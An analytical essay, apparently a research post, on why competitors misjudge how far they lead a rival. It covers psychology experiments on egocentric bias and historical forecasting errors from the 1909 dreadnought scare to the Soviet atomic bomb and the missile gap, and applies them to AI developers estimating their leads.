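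Researchers disagree about whether the error lies in how people judge themselves or in how they judge others. According to IESE Insight, a business school publication, a later study found that people who wrongly think they are above average mostly overestimate themselves, while people who wrongly think they are below average mostly overestimate others. If this also holds for AI developers, those that overrate their lead should check their own test results first.

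The Bayesian account implies that the effect should disappear when people have equal information about both sides. Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) tested this with an imaginary war in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*. They gave 150 students command of armies and rated the strength of various parts of each army, with both sides always equally strong or equally weak. Students who saw ten ratings of their own army and only one of the enemy's put their chance of winning at 67 percent when both armies were strong and 54 percent when both were weak. Those who saw ten ratings of each army put it at 52 and 57 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Moore and Small (2007) also found that such effects weaken when people get accurate information about how others performed.

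People can make the same error when they judge a contest between two others. Kruger and colleagues asked 32 students to predict a trivia contest between someone they knew from high school and a stranger sitting next to them. The students gave their acquaintance a 62 percent chance of winning in easy categories and a 45 percent chance in hard ones. An outside analyst who knows American laboratories well and Chinese ones poorly could therefore make the same error as the American laboratories' staff.

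### How much of the effect is a mistake

Differences in information explain only part of the effect. In the Bayesian example, a developer overrates its position only because it gives its rival a lower estimate. But the 160 students in the trivia game rated their opponents' knowledge of easy categories slightly above their own, and those who judged their own chances still expected to win. These students seem to have estimated their opponents' knowledge fairly and then largely ignored that estimate.

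Ignoring it could still be sensible, because an estimate of a stranger's knowledge is mostly guesswork. To find out how much weight it deserved, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, used this formula for a person's stated chance of winning:

**P = λ × A/(A + B) + (1 − λ) × A/(A + K)**

Here A is the score people expect for themselves, B is the score they expect for the opponent, and K is the score they consider ordinary. The weight λ runs from 0, where people compare themselves only with the ordinary score, to 1, where they compare themselves only with the opponent. Suppose someone expects both players to score 6 in a category where 4 is ordinary. Their stated chance of winning is 50 percent if λ is 1 and 60 percent if λ is 0. If they expect both players to score only 2, it is still 50 percent if λ is 1 but falls to 33 percent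 if λ is 0.

The researchers ran three contests. In one, strangers competed at trivia. In the other two, they listed as many items in a category as they could, such as planets or brands of tools. Before one of the listing contests, each student heard the opponent say how good they expected to be at each category, and why. For each student, the researchers calculated the λ that best matched the stated chances and the λ that would have best predicted which categories the student won.

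| Contest | Average λ in students' answers | Average λ that predicted best | Students who gave the opponent too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.22 | 0.34 | 37% |
| Listing | 0.33 | 0.73 | 73% |
| Listing, after hearing the opponent | 0.57 | 0.84 | 79% |

Some egocentrism was useful, since the best weight to give the opponent was always below 1. But in both listing contests, most students were more egocentric than they should have been. In the trivia contest, the difference could be due to chance. Students gave opponents more weight when they knew more about them, but still not enough.

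How much this excess matters depends on what people need to know. With the best weights, students would have been only slightly better at predicting which categories they would win. In the second listing contest, for instance, the correlation between their predictions and the results would have risen from 0.53 to 0.58. But they were generally more overconfident in easy categories and more underconfident in hard ones than they would have been with those weights. Egocentrism might therefore do little harm to a laboratory that wants to know whether it is stronger in coding or in mathematics. It could do more harm to one deciding whether its overall lead is large enough to allow another two months of safety testing.

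### Warnings, feedback and attention to the opponent

Warning people about this bias helps only partly. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues told some students bluntly that most people neglect their opponents' strengths and weaknesses, and urged them not to. In the trivia contest, the correlation between how easy a category was and how confident students felt fell from 0.71 to 0.42. It also fell in the first listing contest, but it stayed at 0.32 in the contest where students had already heard from their opponents. The warning did not make students better at predicting which categories they would win in any of the contests. They probably gave more weight to all their guesses about the opponent, including the inaccurate ones.

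People also don't learn quickly from results. In *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008), pairs of students played several rounds of trivia and were told both scores after each one. When every round had new categories, the difference in confidence between easy and hard categories barely changed, from 36 points in the first round to 34 in the third. Moore and Cain likewise found no improvement over many rounds of quizzes that never repeated.

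Repeating the same two categories worked better. Over six rounds, the difference fell from 25.5 points to 9.2. But when the students estimated their chances in ten new categories, the difference rose to 36.8 points. They had apparently learned how much their opponent knew about fast food and 1950s films, but not to think about the opponent in general.

People learn faster when they can see why a task is hard for everyone. Fifty students competed at throwing objects onto a target, using one that was easy to aim, such as a beanbag, and one that was hard to aim, such as a paper plate. The difference in confidence between the two objects was 18 points before the first round, 11 before the second and 7 before the sixth. With new objects it was only 8 points, so most of the improvement carried over, although the students had first taken a few practice throws with them in front of each other, which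 may have helped. Anyone watching an opponent's paper plate veer off course can see that the plate is the problem, whereas an opponent's wrong answer about baroque music doesn't show why the question was hard.

Even slight prompts may correct this error. *Would I bet on beating you?* (2011) describes two experiments in which people bet on winning easy and difficult quizzes. People normally bet more on the easy ones, but the difference disappeared when they first completed ten sentences about their opponent, and also when they circled words such as "he" and "she" in an unrelated task. Completing the sentences made people think about their opponent, but it is much less clear why circling pronouns should work. Many findings about such subtle cues have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on that result.

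### What the effect predicts for AI

In AI, a shared benefit might be cheaper compute, a published method or an open-weight model that every developer can build on. If the effect holds, developers will on average become more confident of leading after such a gain, even if their order hasn't changed. A shared hardship might be a worldwide shortage of memory chips, or a training technique that stops working as well for everyone. Developers would then become too pessimistic, because each knows its own delays in detail and can only guess at its rivals'.

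Chinese developers who lost confidence after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022 were not making this error, because the hardship affected only their side. Their American rivals could still buy the chips.

The Bayesian account also implies that developers should become overconfident when gains are larger than they expected. If they expect efficiency to improve threefold every year, another threefold year shouldn't change how they see their position. A sudden breakthrough that several of them reach at the same time should change it much more. Overconfidence should also be greater when it is less obvious that others have the same advantage. Everyone can see that a cut in chip prices helps all buyers, but researchers who discover a method in private can't see that two rivals have discovered it as well, and may credit the whole improvement to their own skill.

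The same habits could affect how developers respond to regulation. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms suggest that competitors may resist a rule that lowers everyone's performance, because each thinks mainly about its own loss. If a new safety test delayed every developer by a month, each might feel it was falling behind, even though their order and the gaps between them stayed the same.

Companies and governments have some protections that the students lacked. They can employ analysts to study their rivals and run the same tests on their own models and any publicly available rival model. This is close to the imaginary war with equal information, in which the effect disappeared. They also compete repeatedly, but each generation of models brings new methods, and the trivia players' error returned in full when the categories were new. Information about unreleased models is still very uneven, because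 a laboratory can test its own next model but not its rival's. Having money at stake may not help much either, judging by the people who paid to learn that their opponents were skilled too.

The effect may also be weaker in some forms of competition. The students mostly performed separately and then compared scores, much as developers do when they test their models. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms leave open whether the effect is as strong in tennis or war, where one side succeeds at the other's expense and can hardly forget that the other is there. Bidding against other developers for a limited supply of chips is more like tennis or war in this respect.

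None of these experiments tested AI developers. Most of the participants were students estimating their chances of winning a contest that would end within the hour, not the length of a lead. The experiments therefore give a reason to expect errors in a particular direction, but they can't be used to estimate how many months a laboratory is likely to overstate its lead by. Public statements by AI executives are poor evidence of the effect, because executives have other reasons to sound confident.

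A researcher could test AI developers by asking several of them, privately and in the same week, to estimate their own chances of having the highest-scoring model in six months. If the answers added up to much more than 100 percent, at least some developers would be overconfident. A total below 100 percent would be less conclusive, since a developer outside the group might win. The researcher would then need to ask again after a shared gain and after a shared setback, to see whether the total rose after the gain and fell after the setback.

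## How American officials misjudged the first Soviet atomic bomb

Unlike the students in the competition experiments, American officials in the 1940s had to estimate how many years their country would be the only one with an atomic bomb. We can compare their dated forecasts with the outcome. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted four years and six weeks. Nearly all the officials had expected it to last longer, some by more than a decade.

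### Four years or twenty

In one of the earliest forecasts, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who advised the government on the bomb, wrote in September 1944 that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. If they were counting from the date of their memorandum, they expected a Soviet bomb in 1947 or 1948, about one to two years too early. If they were counting from the first American explosion, four years would end in July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet test.

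General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected a much longer lead. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three estimates that Groves gave in autumn 1945: 7 to 10 years in September, 5 to 20 in October, and 15 to 20 in November. He gave the last of these at the hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). When the chairman, Brien McMahon, asked whether it was a guess, Groves agreed, but said it was "based on my knowledge of what it took us". He added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

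Scientists who had worked on the bomb also disagreed with one another. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about five years. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". He later called this a bad guess.

The official estimates came from an office that belonged to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and, before 1947, to its predecessor. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the estimates changed.

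| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | In three or four years | The secret would not keep |
| November 1945 | Groves | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in secret | Weak Soviet industry |
| October 1946 | CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 | American experience and Soviet industry |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | Shortage of uranium and equipment |
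| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | Shortage of uranium |
| July 1948 to September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Shortage of uranium and American experience |

The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb implied an American lead of eight years, about twice the actual lead. The error was proportionally larger for the time remaining. In July 1949, the agency thought the Soviets would probably need another four years, but they needed only two months.

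Mid-1950, the earliest date in the July 1949 estimate, was meant to be cautious. According to a State Department note that accompanied the estimate, military planners wanted to be safe, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The Soviet test still came about ten months before mid-1950.

Gordin points out that forecasters rarely said what they meant by having a bomb, which could be anything from a working reactor to a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. The CIA gave mid-1953 as the date of the first Soviet bomb, which would have been a reasonable forecast of when the Soviets could fight an atomic war. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953.

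### What the forecasters thought the Soviets lacked

Few forecasters doubted that Soviet scientists could master the physics. Groves expected them to need only about two years for the basic science. He based his longer estimates on how hard it would be to build the factories needed to make a bomb, and the CIA based its estimates largely on a shortage of uranium.

**Published knowledge** was the easiest input for officials to judge, since they had released it themselves. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. McMahon reminded Groves that the report had circulated around the world. Groves replied that it contained only the science that "was known or could be easily deduced". Steury lists the report among the sources of help that the CIA's timetable left out, but doesn't estimate how much time it saved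 the Soviets.

The Soviets also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started. Groves recognised part of this advantage. He told the senators that choosing the right technical route had become less important "because people know that we were successful". He still kept his forecast at 15 to 20 years.

Several well-placed spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets details that the Smyth Report left out. Gordin finds that none of the main forecasts explicitly took espionage into account, and that Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it. Even in July 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, CIA analysts didn't believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the project.

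Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The British forecast would then have been about right. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years too late, so ignorance of the spies explains only part of the agency's error.

**German specialists** were much easier to track. By August 1945 Western intelligence knew that the uranium expert Nikolaus Riehl and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz had gone to work for the Soviets. In 1946 another German physicist, Adolf Krebs, went to the Soviet Union for a job interview with Riehl and then walked into western Berlin. He reported that Riehl's team was already producing uranium on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, near Moscow. CIA analysts knew about the specialists but judged that the Soviets' lack of good ore cancelled out their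 contribution.

Uranium ore mattered most in the CIA's reasoning. An American and British trust had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which slowed the Soviets down. American ore could contain 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. But the analysts estimated Soviet reserves from geological surveys made before the war, when uranium had few uses and hardly anyone had looked for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains that the analysts didn't know about.

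The CIA also had strong evidence that its figures were too low. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no large-scale use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. A rail document later showed three wagonloads of calcium leaving for Elektrostal.

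In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material in one type of bomb. They then rejected this conclusion because they had estimated that the Soviets didn't have enough ore for such a project. They treated that estimate as a fact, even though the calcium was the best evidence against it.

In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that Soviet ore reserves were larger than previously thought. The agency raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first one. It had some reason to expect delays, having learned that in summer 1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress".

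By July 1949 the analysts believed that about four-fifths of the uranium the Soviets were mining came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. They also had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. They calculated that the Soviets couldn't make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. The Soviets had chosen the alternative, graphite. The analysts hadn't ruled this out, but they had found no sign that the Soviets were making suitable graphite.

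### American experience as a timetable

Groves saw industrial plant as the main obstacle to a Soviet bomb. In May and June 1945 he heard from executives of the companies that had built the American plants (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). An official from the chemical company DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, said that Soviet mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death". He did not think the Soviets would build a plant like Hanford, where the Manhattan Project made its plutonium, in their lifetimes.

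Other executives' estimates were much closer to the truth. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought they could get an electromagnetic plant, which separates bomb-grade uranium, fully working in as little as three years if they used German experts. A vice president of Union Carbide gave the longest estimate, ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which also separates bomb-grade uranium. But a country needs only one working method, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded that the Soviets must have had a production reactor running since about October 1948, little more than three years after Hiroshima.

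Groves also misjudged how much the Soviet government would sacrifice. He told the senators in November 1945 that, as far as he knew, no other country was yet making a determined effort, and he wondered how those countries could afford one. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the obstacles that most slowed the Soviets. But Groves did not foresee that Stalin would force a ruined economy to overcome them, at the expense of civilians and with factories seized from Central and Eastern Europe.

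Houghton blames the error on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things as one would do them oneself, but most of the CIA's error came from assuming that the Soviets would be slower than the Americans. In June 1947 its analysts believed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor like the one the United States had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in 31 months. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". Copying the American timetable would therefore have given a date only about four months too late.

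Groves's error also differs from the shared-circumstance effect, in which a hard task makes people too pessimistic about winning. Groves had already overcome the difficulties of building a bomb, so he could treat each one as a reason to expect the Soviets to fail.

### Why the shorter forecast didn't prevail

Bush and Conant wrote their memorandum because they feared that President Roosevelt believed the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves after the war, according to historians cited in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). They wanted an international organisation that could inspect laboratories and factories everywhere, and used their forecast to argue for it. They gave the memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, but neither he nor Bush passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

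Stimson's own warning was vaguer, and was consistent with a lead of either four years or twenty. In April 1945 he briefed Truman, who had just become president, from notes titled *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945). He wrote that no other country could reach the American position "for some years", but that the United States almost certainly couldn't stay alone in it indefinitely.

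Groves's forecast suited officials who wanted to use the monopoly. According to the Department of Energy history, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use them to make the Soviets more manageable. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that in October 1945 Byrnes said he was in "closest agreement" with Groves's views and that it was too early to discuss international cooperation. He may have chosen the forecast to fit the policy, or he may have sincerely believed both. The armed services had similar incentives. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet weapon, while the Navy favoured later ones.

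Groves was also arguably the best-informed person in the debate. Only he knew about every part of the Manhattan Project, and he knew about the secret purchases of uranium. Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to forecast a later Soviet bomb. Their information was mostly true, but it was about American difficulties and American control of ore. They could learn little from it about what was happening in the Soviet Union, where the United States had no agents.

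### The estimate that outlived the test

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test. Six days later Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Yet on 20 September Hillenkoetter's analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

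According to Burr, this happened because these analysts were almost entirely cut off from scientific intelligence and copied the date from an interagency committee. Secrecy probably contributed, because officials kept test-detection work from anyone who didn't need to know about it. The analysts were also busy with other matters. Steury counts about 80 estimates by their office between 1946 and 1949, none of them specifically about the Soviet bomb.

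In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, a date he had earlier called only remotely possible. McMahon then read aloud the most probable date, mid-1953, and another senator called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate". The agency's written account later that month compared the test only with the mid-1950 date. Anyone who gives both an earliest date and a most probable one can later cite whichever looks better, so a fair assessment has to compare the outcome with both.

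### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950, five months after the test, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Bush and Conant had discussed such bombs in their 1944 memorandum, but pressure to build one grew once the government had confirmed the Soviet test, as the encyclopedia article *Joe 1* describes. Even after the test, the government's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort in October 1949.

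It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the Soviet bomb and how much from the surprise. An accurate forecast would have let American officials debate their response before the test, though it would not have stopped the Soviets. Instead, the officials decided within months of the test, and in April 1950 a government report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb. The Soviets had kept their test secret because they feared the news would lead the United States to speed up its weapons programme.

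The next American lead was much shorter. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the timing again shocked the United States.

American officials also overestimated Soviet capabilities. In October 1949, only weeks after the government had still thought the Soviet Union was years from a bomb, the Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. Burr says this judgment had little to do with the actual situation.

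### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gordin briefly compares these forecasts with predictions of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In both cases, competing organisations hold private information and forecasters are vague about what they are predicting. He considers the Soviet bomb easier to forecast, because the Americans were watching a single rival and already knew how to build an atomic bomb.

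Knowing that something can be done helps followers build both bombs and AI models. It helped DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1, but it saved the Soviets less time than one might expect. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster since, although every later one knew it could be done. They all still had to obtain enough uranium or plutonium.

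A spy who copied every drawing from the Manhattan Project would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb. AI has no exact equivalent of that requirement, because a model's weights are the finished product. Stealing them could eliminate most of a lead in AI, whereas espionage saved the Soviets only a year or two. This is a reason to expect shorter leads in AI than in nuclear weapons, at least for models whose weights are stolen or leaked.

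Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to uranium and industrial plant, and American limits on chip sales to China resemble the earlier attempt to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. Control of uranium slowed the Soviets much less than the CIA thought, because they found more ore and used low-grade ore. Chinese developers have similar ways around a shortage of chips. Chips may still be easier to control than uranium, since a country can find its own ore but has to buy or build the machines that make chips. An analyst who forecasts China's progress from its supply of chips should at least look for the equivalent of the Bitterfeld calcium, such as purchases of electricity or cooling equipment that are too large for the estimated number of chips.

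The two kinds of lead also end differently. The American monopoly ended with a single explosion, even though the United States still had far more bombs. Groves told the senators that being a few steps ahead would be no use if rivals were close behind "and they have enough". An AI developer that matches last year's best model is usually still behind, but if that model can already carry out a serious cyberattack, the leader's better model doesn't remove the danger.

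## Races in which the rival was overestimated, from 1909 to the missile gap

American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. But in four other cases between 1909 and 1961, officials or scientists in Britain and the United States overestimated how fast a rival was building warships, an atomic bomb, bombers or missiles.

### The dreadnought scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier ones that they all looked out of date. Britain had the most to lose from this. The Spectator (1908) cited an Admiralty paper from the previous year that listed 39 completed first-class battleships for Britain and 11 for Germany. But any country with large enough shipyards could copy the new design, so if only dreadnoughts counted, both navies were starting again from almost nothing. The magazine thought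 it would be "fatal" to count that way, but many politicians did.

In autumn 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that German shipyards had received orders for large warships about six months early and were already collecting materials. Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that this led the Admiralty to raise its forecast of Germany's dreadnoughts by spring 1912 from 13 to 17, and that it thought 21 possible. According to The Economist's *The Naval Scare of 1909* (1912), the opposition leader Arthur Balfour suggested 25, which the prime minister called a physical impossibility.

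Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, asked Parliament for four new dreadnoughts and permission to order four more. Crowds and newspapers demanded all eight, and in July 1909 the government agreed. It expected this to give Britain 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17 in 1912. British policy was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined, so a margin of three over Germany alone looked dangerous.

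Winston Churchill, who succeeded McKenna, later told Parliament that Germany had nine dreadnoughts on 31 March 1912 and Britain had fifteen (Hansard, *Dreadnoughts construction*). Seligmann counts ten German ships by that spring. By Churchill's figures, the Admiralty had overestimated the German fleet by almost 90 percent and its own by a third. Britain led by six ships, twice the margin the Admiralty had expected, even though none of the four extra ships was ready.

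Most of the intelligence behind the scare was accurate. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, walked onto the ice beside a shipyard in Danzig and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract wasn't due until April. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done so to get a better price.

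The Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. Its head of intelligence thought Germany could complete a battleship in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. British attachés had toured the excellent German yards and Krupp gun works, but they knew much less about the German navy's habit of changing designs during construction, or about the armour makers, whose near-monopoly let them deliver late. If attaché Philip Dumas's later recollection is right, he told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the yards were starting early for an innocent reason, to keep their workers busy during a slump.

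The British government was slow to correct its overestimate. In March 1910, McKenna would not say whether he still expected 17 German ships (Hansard, 1910). By February 1911 Germany had five dreadnoughts, and McKenna admitted that the four ships behind the scare were still unfinished. That month another member of Parliament asked why the government had ordered the four extra British ships after Germany had said it would have only 13. McKenna replied that a proper answer would be too long for question time (Hansard, 1911). A year later Churchill explained that McKenna had been speaking of Germany's "potential" rate of construction, not its actual rate (Hansard, 1912). The CIA's director retreated in a similar way after the first Soviet atomic test.

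### The German atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb also began with fear of a German lead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several of the physicists who urged the United States to act were refugees from Hitler. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes how the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

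Germany gave up on an atomic bomb in June 1942, six months before physicists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction. Its leaders had heard that one would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The Americans were racing alone for most of the project, although they had no way of knowing it.

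An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe in search of German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientists read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to making one. The correction came almost two and a half years after the German decision.

Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project because there was no German bomb to deter. He had already begun to doubt that the Germans would finish first, since even the Americans were taking so long. According to Belfield, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. But a reader who commented on Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists had much the same information as Rotblat, so secrecy can't fully explain why they stayed.

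The war with Japan was another reason to continue, and some officials already hoped the bomb would give the United States an advantage over the Soviet Union. Large projects are also hard to stop. By late 1944 the factories existed, thousands of people had moved to remote sites to work on the bomb, and they were within a year of finding out whether it worked. Fear of Germany is a much better explanation for why the project started than for why it continued.

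Unlike in the other cases, nobody seems to have made a precise forecast that we can compare with the outcome. The scientists thought a German bomb was possible and a German monopoly would be a catastrophe. They could have been right to worry even if a German bomb was fairly unlikely.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies feared that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. According to Belfield, the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimates of 1954 to 1957 put the Soviet long-range force in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. But the Soviet Union had only 30 of the new M-4 bombers in 1956. It produced only 93 in all, and their range was too short to properly threaten the continental United States.

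These numbers somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the American total includes medium bombers, while the Soviet figure leaves out both medium bombers and the Tu-95, a second type of heavy bomber. In the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from February 1960, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 1,100 medium bombers but only 135 heavy bombers, which mattered most for an attack on America.

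Photographs did much to correct the error. In July 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and its photographs did not show the bombers that the Air Force expected. The agencies still disagreed in February 1960. Most expected the Soviet heavy bomber force to peak at 150 and then shrink. Air Force intelligence expected it to reach 200 by 1963, while Army intelligence expected it to fall to 75.

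### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months later. The United States completed its first fully successful ICBM test more than a year after Sputnik. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled that by summer 1958 the Air Force and CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

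The estimates then fell sharply. The table gives the number of missiles or launchers that the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have ready.

| Date and source of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
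| June 1961, most probable range | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 (current strength) | 75 to 125 |
| Later evidence | 4 | 105 to 120 (October) |

The August 1960 figures for 1963 come from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The agencies couldn't agree on one forecast, so they chose among three hypothetical Soviet programmes. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the corresponding figures for 1961.

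Ellsberg gives the figure of four Soviet missiles, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time, so the missile gap was about ten to one in its favour. US intelligence agencies corrected their estimate in September 1961. Belfield dates the discovery to the June estimate, but in June the agencies still thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers.

#### How analysts counted missiles they couldn't see

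The CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), shows how the analysts arrived at 50 to 100. They had examined about 100 possible Soviet ICBM deployment sites and rejected all but about a dozen, but they had not confirmed any launch site outside the test range. They knew that photography and other sources had covered only part of the country, so they had to decide how much they were missing.

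The analysts first estimated that one large factory could build 10 to 15 missiles a month at full speed, which would have provided some 125 to 200 for military use by mid-1961. They admitted they had no firm evidence about the real rate. They thought launch sites were the main constraint, since each took 18 to 24 months to build, and estimated that the Soviet Union could add 50 to 100 launchers a year.

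The analysts also asked how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. They calculated that about 50 launchers would be enough to hit the 25 largest American urban areas, and that about 200 would threaten both the bomber bases and the less protected missile sites. They acknowledged that they had used American criteria. They based the final range mainly on their "sense of the tempo" of the Soviet programme and on a judgement about what they had probably failed to see.

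Some officials had taken the same lack of sightings as evidence that the Soviets had fewer ICBMs than estimated. In April 1960 an interagency working group reported that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The official estimate was that 35 ICBMs would be on launchers by mid-1960. In August 1960, Army intelligence objected that much of the evidence consisted of failed searches, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

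The Army was right that the Soviet missile force was being overestimated, but failing to find missiles is strong evidence of their absence only if the search would probably have found them. U-2 flights had covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the question, and flights over the country ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes.

#### What the satellites changed

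The United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret photographic satellite, in August 1960. Over the following year the satellites covered far more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had. Gresham, a military historian, credits Corona and other new sources with making the estimates reliable enough to guide national policy. The agencies also had documents describing trouble in the Soviet ICBM programme from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, this material contradicted expectations so strongly that it took a while to affect the estimates.

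In September 1961 the agencies issued a special revision, the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, including two in unsuspected places, and had found nothing at many of the sites they had suspected. The analysts knew what to look for because the launch sites closely resembled installations at the test range.

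The analysts also had a better explanation for the small force. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but enormous, and crews had to move it by rail. Around 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and develop a smaller replacement. In earlier estimates, analysts had treated a successful missile test as the start of a large deployment.

Air Force intelligence rejected the revision. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120, close to what the other agencies had forecast.

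### Why the estimates were too high

The officials who made these mistakes often used what a rival could build to forecast what it would build. The Conservative politician Arthur Lee defended this approach in a March 1909 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Vote of censure*. He argued that Germany's current intentions were irrelevant, because a government can change its mind in a week but Britain would need at least two years to build a battleship in response.

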